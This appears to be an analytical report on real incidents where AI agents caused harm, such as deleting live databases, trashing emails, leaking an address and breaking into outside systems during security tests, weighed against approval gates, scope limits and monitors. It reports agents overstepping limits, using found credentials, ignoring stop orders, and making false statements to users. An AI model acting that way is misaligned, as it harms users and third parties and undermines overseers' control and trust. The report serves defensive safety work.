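| Incident | Harmful action | What the user had authorised | Gate on that action | Reversed? | Would a gate on deletion have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
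| Replit database, July 2025 | Deleting records from a live database | No changes at all | Instruction only | Yes | Probably |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Moving hundreds of emails to the trash or archive | Suggestions only | An instruction; any enforced setting is unknown | Unknown, but probably reversible | Probably |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Deleting the storage that held a live database | Routine work on a test system | Instruction only, as far as is known | Yes, more than 30 hours later | Only if it recognised the request and identified the database |
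| Anthropic's branches | Deleting shared branches of code | Cleaning up old branches | Unknown | Unknown | Only if it listed the branches |

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the business software industry. He was using the AI agent of Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

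Fortune (2025) described the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to live systems. According to SaaStr, it consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the version under development and the live app used the same database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the main facts and called the deletion "unacceptable".

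The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so it may have just given a wrong answer. This possibility is also a reason to distrust the agent's explanation that it deleted the data because it "panicked" when its queries returned nothing.

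An approval request would probably have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin had insisted that nothing should change. The requirement would have had to cover development as well as production, because one database served both. Requiring approval for every action could also have stopped the deletion, but SaaStr had spent more than 100 hours building with the agent, and few people would still be reading each request by then.

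Replit responded by separating the two databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### The researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. The request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but OpenClaw started clearing the inbox without waiting.

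Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier conversation because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the large inbox reached that limit, and the order to wait was lost when the chat was condensed. A leftover instruction to be proactive may also have contributed. Yue had removed the ones she could find before the incident, but she thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

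Yue's screenshots show that she asked what was going on at 6.00 pm, then ordered the agent to stop three times, at 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03. It kept running commands until she reached the Mac mini and shut down its processes. Tom's Hardware counts only two orders to stop, and adds that readers told Yue about a fixed command in OpenClaw, the single word "stop". All three of her orders contained other words, so OpenClaw may have had an emergency stop that someone in a panic was unlikely to trigger.

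The loss was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes a message in which the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archiving does not delete emails, and the agent's commands were directed at Gmail, which normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. None of these accounts establishes whether Yue restored the messages.

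OpenClaw's *Exec Approvals* (2026), in a version from just before the incident, describes an enforced alternative, a check on commands that run on the user's real computer. A command must comply with a policy, be on a list of permitted commands and, if the user wants, receive approval. Nobody has published how Yue configured her agent. Requiring approval before it trashed email would probably have stopped the first batch, since she was at her phone and objected within a minute or so.

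### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account of how it happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential failed to match.
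2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database.

The agent deleted a storage volume in nine seconds, though nobody had asked it to. It later quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Taken literally, the rule didn't cover storage volumes, so software that enforced it word for word would still have allowed the request.

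Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that customers could not limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers could already restrict tokens to a workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens apply to where a token works but not to what it can do. Crane needed a token that could manage web addresses but not delete volumes. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth has permissions for particular operations, and Railway designed it for third-party apps.

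Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the deleted volume, so the only copy left was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides confirmed the data was recovered within 30 minutes of Crane reaching Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper.

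Those 30 minutes don't include the preceding day or more, when people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. It is unclear why contact took so long. In his post, Crane quotes a dismayed reply from Cooper soon after the deletion, then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

An approval request in Cursor might not have prevented the deletion. The agent used a general command for sending web requests, so an approval requirement on a separate "delete" tool would not have applied. A person shown the command would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits, but nothing to indicate that rental firms depended on that volume. The agent's explanation was that it had mistaken the volume for a staging one. If the request had repeated that mistake, a busy programmer might well have approved it.

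### Branches, live databases and linked folders

Anthropic's log of incidents from its own use of agents includes a deletion that an employee had partly requested. The employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and deleted them. The employee may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A request to approve "cleaning up branches" would only have repeated the instruction, but a list of the branches that identified them as being on the shared server would have given the employee a reason to refuse.

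*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, July 2026) reports a case that resembles PocketOS but ended worse. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 unrestricted rights, and it mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's allegation against Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders somewhere else. If a program follows a junction instead of just removing it, deleting a temporary folder can also erase the files in the folder it points to. An approval gate could therefore correctly recognise the action as a deletion and name the right folder in its request, but the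 user would still not know which files they were about to lose.

### How instructions and credentials failed

Instructions meant to restrain the agents failed in different ways in the three main cases. Replit's agent violated a freeze that Lemkin had repeated many times. OpenClaw appears to have lost its instruction during compaction, and the PocketOS rule covered the wrong kind of command. OpenClaw later wrote Yue's requirement into a memory file that survives compaction, which makes the rule harder to lose but doesn't enforce it.

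Yue said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. That inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks did not test whether the instruction would survive it. A test system predicts an agent's behaviour only if it reproduces the conditions that cause failures, which for an inbox include its size.

At PocketOS, broad credentials allowed an agent's bad plan to cause data loss. Nobody gave the agent the token for this task, but it could read the file that contained the token. In a similar case in Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In practice, an agent's permissions include those of every usable credential it can find. If a policy checks deletions but doesn't restrict reading, an agent can therefore find credentials that let it delete data in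 a way the policy doesn't check.

Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, from honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach. The PocketOS agent was overeager and also made such a mistake. A gate can catch the overeager behaviour by comparing the action with the task, since nobody had asked for a deletion. The mistake about the deletion's effects is harder to catch if the gate relies on the agent's own description. Railway's records of which volume belongs to which application are more reliable.

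Speed also matters when users watch an agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step. Yue tried to interrupt an agent over three minutes and failed. A deletion that takes nine seconds barely leaves time to read the command.

### Approval prompts and the alternatives

An approval prompt is one way to protect data from deletion, but most other protections don't depend on someone making the right decision when a prompt appears.

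| Safeguard | What it needs in order to work | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Software that recognises the deletion, and a person who can see what it will remove | Deletions that the person wrongly approves |
| Delayed deletion | Someone who notices the loss before the delay ends | Losses that nobody notices in time |
| Separate backups | A recent copy that the agent's credentials can't reach | Work done since the last copy |
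| Narrower credentials | Sensible limits, and no broader credential within reach | Data inside the permitted area |
| Refusal by the service | A service that can tell which data to protect | Data held anywhere without such a rule |

The prompt can prevent a loss because it comes before the deletion, but the person answering it may approve a needless deletion, as many of Yan's participants did with the old timesheet.

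Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to change their minds, but it carried out requests from software immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had come to rely on immediate deletion. The delay therefore protected people, who could read a warning, but not an agent acting on a guess. Railway has since extended the delay to software requests and to the backups.

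A delay works best for losses that people notice quickly. PocketOS would have noticed a missing database within hours, but a deleted archive of old contracts might go unnoticed until someone needed it. The length of the delay also matters, because if an agent deleted something at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay would end on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

Approval prompts also work well with delays before deletion becomes permanent. Suppose people wrongly approve 35 of every 100 unwanted deletions and fail to notice 10 of every 100 before the delay runs out. The prompt alone would leave 35 permanent losses and the delay alone would leave 10. Together they would leave 3.5 if the failures were independent. The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because a person who has just approved a deletion has little reason to check what it removed.

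Backups limit data loss, but restoring one can take time and create new risks. Replit now makes users type "restore" before it switches a live database to an earlier copy. The newer data still exist after the switch, but users need Replit's support staff to recover them. An agent that restores a backup to repair its own mistake therefore needs a check on that action too.

Limiting every token within the agent's reach to one environment would have protected PocketOS. Railway also offers a connection made for agents, with short-lived permissions and a fixed set of tools, and the user chooses which projects it can access. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, and the connection offers no protection if a more powerful token is in a nearby file, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that it makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

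Having the service refuse the deletion covers the most cases, because the refusal applies whether the agent uses a special tool, a shell command or a browser. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent could type the name, so a code sent to a phone is better, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages. The check would also block legitimate scripts that delete old data every night, so a service might require it only for volumes that a live application is using.

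For files and databases, an approval request is best used to supplement a way of undoing the deletion. No backup can restore the traveller's old hotel booking, so the approval request is the main safeguard in that case.

### Missing safe runs and loud failures

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the deletions that went well. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collected 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If agents had performed 10,000 deletions in that period, 188 harmful ones would be a rate of almost 2%, but if they had performed a billion, the rate would be about one in five million.

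Incidents are also more likely to be reported when they make stories that people want to share. Yue's post had close to 10 million views according to Fortune (2026), probably helped by her job in AI safety, and Crane's had 6.8 million according to Leib. In the autumn of 2026, Tom's Hardware published two more such stories, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* and *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Minor deletions, such as the loss of a spare copy of a spreadsheet, don't make headlines even if they happen every day.

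Incident databases share this bias because they rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on Yue's inbox is based on one news article, and an editor created it almost four months after the event. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from the news automatically. A rise in its count could mean that agents are causing more damage, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

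Accounts of these incidents also get details wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Windows Central wrote that Replit's agent had deleted a company's code, when it had deleted a database. Leib's report for ABC News describes Cursor as Railway's product, which it isn't. The people involved have their own interests. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time of the post, and Abdelwahab's reply also advertises Railway's safer tools.

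Incidents are weakest as evidence about gates that work. If Lemkin had received a request to delete 1,206 records and refused it, no data would have been lost and there would probably have been no story. Published failures will therefore include many agents without an effective gate, whether such agents are common or rare. Anthropic's log is somewhat better in this respect because it includes attempts as well as completed damage, but it covers only the misbehaviour that staff at one company noticed.

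## Incidents involving messages, payments and access to systems

Agents have also done harm by posting content, sending messages, making purchases and giving people access to accounts. Unlike deleting a file that has a backup, disclosing an address to a stranger can't be undone. As with the deletions, the most important factors are what the user had authorised and whether software enforced a check on the action.

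### The post on Meta's forum

In March 2026, an employee at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, a technology news outlet, broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report. The harm took several steps:

1. The agent posted its answer on the forum, although the engineer had not approved a reply.
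2. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which NDTV describes as flawed.
3. That set off a chain of effects that gave some engineers access to company and user data they had no authorisation to see.
4. The exposure lasted about two hours.

The tool call that mattered was a forum post, which looks low-risk because only colleagues see it and someone can correct it. The agent did not change who could see the data, so a gate on changes to access rights would not have been triggered if it covered only the agent's tool calls.

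Requiring approval before the agent posted would probably have prevented the incident. The engineer had wanted an analysis, and an approval request would have revealed that the agent was about to publish one. But an engineer who found the analysis plausible might have approved the post or pasted the analysis into the forum by hand, and the colleague could then have made the same mistake. Like military software that recommends targets, the agent gave advice, and a person acted on it and took the harmful step.

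Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach. A company can require a second person to review any change that opens access to sensitive data, and that rule works whether bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget also cites a source who saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, but suggests this may have been luck.

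### The seller's address

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can act across a user's apps. Later that month, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard Robb was selling and gave the buyer his home address.

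The buyer reached the building at about 9.15 pm and sent several messages. At 9.27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9.38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day. These times rely on the agent's own account, in a message to Robb that he published as a screenshot.

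That evening, Muse agreed on a price, disclosed an address, made an appointment and told the buyer something false, all by sending Marketplace messages. A rule for "sending" treats all of these the same as a reply that the keyboard is still available.

Robb and Meta disagreed about what Robb had authorised. David Singleton, who works on Muse, said that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that it had asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Singleton's statement didn't establish what had happened in Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove that Muse had exceeded a permission.

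Robb later gave an explanation that fits most of both accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he said a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup, but he had expected to be asked for approval again before anyone visited. If so, Muse may have acted within its permission but done something its user would have refused.

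Muse has an enforced check on what leaves its cloud computer. SiliconANGLE describes a separate monitor, Sentinel, that tries to match everything going out to an existing policy that authorises it. If Robb's setting allowed Marketplace replies in general, a reply containing his address would match. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. These scope limits are useful, but none restricts what a message may contain.

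Requiring approval for every message would have protected Robb but defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to spare him the bargaining. If Muse had written 40 replies that day, Robb would have had 40 requests to read. Requiring approval only for giving out an address or agreeing to a meeting might have meant one or two requests. Meta's executives told Axios that they wanted to avoid reflexive approval, and this narrower requirement would also serve that aim.

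Robb later told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. The rule is right, but if Muse keeps it only as text in its instructions, the rule could fail as Yue's order to OpenClaw did.

Nobody could reverse the disclosure, but its consequences were mild. Robb's building has security, and he and the buyer made amends, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). Sataua also quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, who says that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw the access later, he says, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen.

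MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Montana's attorney general is leading an investigation into claims that Muse also showed users other people's bank balances. These are allegations, and a small blog is weak evidence for them. But a control on outgoing messages would not prevent this kind of leak, because the agent is answering its own user. The service has to separate users' data before the agent can read any of it.

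### The egg purchase

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", according to the AI Incident Database, and supplied an address. In under ten minutes Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for a total of $31.43.

OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. When Operator launched, Futurism quoted the company as saying that the agent "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. The rule covered the right types of action, but the purchase still went through without approval. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. In the NZ Herald's version of the column, the company also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

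That wording suggests the model itself had to recognise when to ask for approval. A check that runs only if the agent requests it offers little more protection than an instruction. If software outside the model had blocked the order until Fowler approved it, Fowler would have seen a total of more than $31 for a dozen eggs and would almost certainly have refused.

The request was also slightly ambiguous, because someone who asks for the cheapest eggs "I can have delivered" and gives an address might want the eggs ordered. OpenAI promised to make confirmation requirements stricter and to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. Stricter confirmation is the more dependable remedy if software enforces it.

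Account access also contributed. Operator needed Fowler's logins to search grocery delivery services, and the same logins let it make purchases.

OpenAI later moved these abilities into ChatGPT's agent mode. AARP reports that the agent asks before it makes a purchase and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Unlike the fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet, that training leaves the decision to the model.

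One purchase from early 2025 can't show how often agents now spend money without permission, and neither can a count of news stories. A low count might mean that payment gates work, or that agents rarely have the chance, since few people in YouGov's poll would let an AI spend much without approval. Incidents are also likely to be under-reported, because Fowler had a newspaper column but most people who receive unwanted eggs will ask the shop for a refund or keep them.

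### Instagram's account recovery tool

Robb and Fowler were the people their agents were supposed to serve. In the Instagram case, the person giving the instructions was the attacker.

Meta gave Instagram an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, using a connection that appeared to come from near the owner's home. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker could use the code to reset the password. Attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on accounts belonging to the Obama White House and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. They also said they had taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

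According to Gizmodo, the breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek reports that it may have affected 20,225 people. Meta counted everyone whose password the tool had reset, who lacked two-factor authentication and whose account an attacker had probably entered. The figure is an upper bound because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

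Krebs quotes Ian Goldin, a security researcher, who compares such assistants to human support staff because attackers can trick both. Meta gives a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. It says that the support tool "worked properly" and that the fault was a bug in separate code. That code should have rejected an email address that did not match the one on the account, but it sent the reset link anyway.

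Meta described its AI product as working while attackers were using it to take over accounts. A company could be expected to say this, but the explanation matters for oversight. If Meta is right, the attack didn't depend on manipulating the model, and a model that was better at resisting manipulation might not have prevented it. Protection would have had to come from ordinary software that compared two addresses.

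An approval check based on action type could easily have flagged a password reset as sensitive. But the usual approval request goes to the person in the conversation, who in this case was the attacker and would have said yes. The request has to reach the account's owner by a route the attacker doesn't control, such as the email address or phone number already on file. Passing the case to an employee would help only if the employee also confirmed the reset with the owner that way.

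Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that had it. Attackers could reset the passwords of these accounts but could not log in. The check took place after the agent had finished, and nothing said to the agent could remove it.

Identity checks make account recovery harder for people who are locked out because they've lost the old email address. For them, Instagram could send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before changing anything. This resembles Railway's delay before a deletion becomes permanent, and the wait would inconvenience the owner much less than a theft would.

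Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to authenticate again. These steps returned control of the accounts to their owners but could not undo any reading of private messages. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen.

### Security tests connected to the internet

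In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the models had access.

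In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

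The models were assigned to break into systems, so the action type could not separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they would also have stopped the tests, because the opening instructions would have triggered them before any model had left the exercise. The classifiers also flagged many actions against the fictional targets.

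Whether an action was legitimate or illegal depended on its target, as it does in the law of war. Opus 4.7 matched a name and attacked the wrong organisation, as a weapon may attack something that merely fits its target profile. A person approving each attack might have made the same mistake, because the people running the tests also believed that the environment was closed.

#### How far the false belief explains the attacks

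In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think the systems were simulated. By September, the company had revised its assessment, concluding that the models had also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

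To test this, researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

The false description of the environment therefore contributed to the incidents but doesn't fully excuse the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

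#### What automated reviewers would have blocked

Anthropic also ran the automated reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode on the records of three incidents. A small number of restarted runs showed what each model tended to do after being blocked.

| Model | Actions the reviewer would have denied | Usual behaviour after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions, which the reviewer blocked again |
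| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real target but continued to explore |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic believes that the reviewer would have prevented the harm in the first two cases. To let legitimate work continue, the reviewer had been instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. The figure for the research model may be low because this run looked like an ordinary exercise, so the instruction also let the attack through.

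A single permitted action may cause the damage, so the share of denied actions does not measure the chance of preventing harm. For Mythos 5, repeated denials would have mattered more than any single denial, because auto mode would then have involved the user. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model could have completed the attack without the user finding out.

Another monitor, which reviews runs after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This is good evidence for the design of auto mode, whose reviewer never sees the agent's explanations.

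#### Harm that nobody reported

Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The first search covered 141,006 runs and missed one incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

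Incident collections built on news reports would have missed all of this. Unlike the deletion cases, the search also gives a count of runs in which nothing similar happened. But six harmful runs among 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour, because Anthropic selected runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, and many of those may have given it no real opportunity to attack anyone.

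### Matching the cases to the controls

The table gives a judgement on how each kind of control would have affected each case. "Enough" means the control would probably have prevented the main harm on its own.

| Case | Gate on the action type | Scope limit or identity check | Limit on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum | Enough, if it covered posting | Enough, if the agent could only read the forum | No effect |
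| Robb's address | Enough, if it covered addresses or meetings | Enough, if messages could not contain the address | No effect |
| Operator's eggs | Enough, if software outside the model enforced it | Enough, if the login could not place orders | No effect |
| Instagram accounts | Not enough, since the attacker would approve | Enough, if the owner had to confirm | Fewer accounts lost |
| Opus 4.7 test | Unlikely to help | Enough, if the network was closed | Might have ended the run earlier |
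| Mythos 5 test | Might have exposed the problem | Enough, if the network was closed | Might have ended the run earlier |
| Research model test | Unlikely to help | Enough, if the network was closed | Would have helped, by capping the number of targets |
| Early Opus 4.6 test | Unclear | Enough, if the network was closed | Would have helped, by letting the model stop |

An approval gate on the action type would probably have prevented the forum post, the disclosure of Robb's address and the egg purchase. In these three cases, the person asked to approve the action would have been the rightful user and could have recognised the mistake from the request itself. The Instagram accounts needed an identity check instead, and the security tests needed a scope limit. As with the deletions, this count cannot be used to estimate how often gates work.

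The Mythos 5 test is hard to classify. To publish the package, the model first had to open an email account and an account with the package repository. It also tried, without success, to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. Anthropic says that having to go to these lengths would probably have made a human participant realize that this was no longer an exercise. If payments, new accounts or publishing had required human approval, a reviewer would have seen one of these steps and could have recognized the problem by asking why a sealed simulation required a phone number.

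The security tests also show why a scope limit needs enforcement. None of the instructions stated which systems the models could attack, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Yang and colleagues' reruns with stated limits support this view. But the instructions in the security tests already contained one false statement about the network, and a closed connection keeps a model off the internet even when its instructions are wrong.

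Limits on the whole run would have been useful mainly as a second defence. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a budget to run out. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after they had trouble reaching the assigned target. A circuit breaker like the one Podala Narasimha proposes, which stops an agent after repeated failures, might have ended those runs before any attack. The early Opus 4.6 instead needed a working way to give up.

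A limit on each conversation would not have helped Instagram, because a single theft took only a few messages. The unusual pattern was visible only across conversations, in the number of reset links going to addresses that Instagram had never linked to the account. An automatic alert on that number could have shortened a breach that lasted more than six weeks. But if most of the thefts came in the last weekend of May, when instructions were spreading on Telegram, the alert would have shortened the breach by hours rather than weeks.
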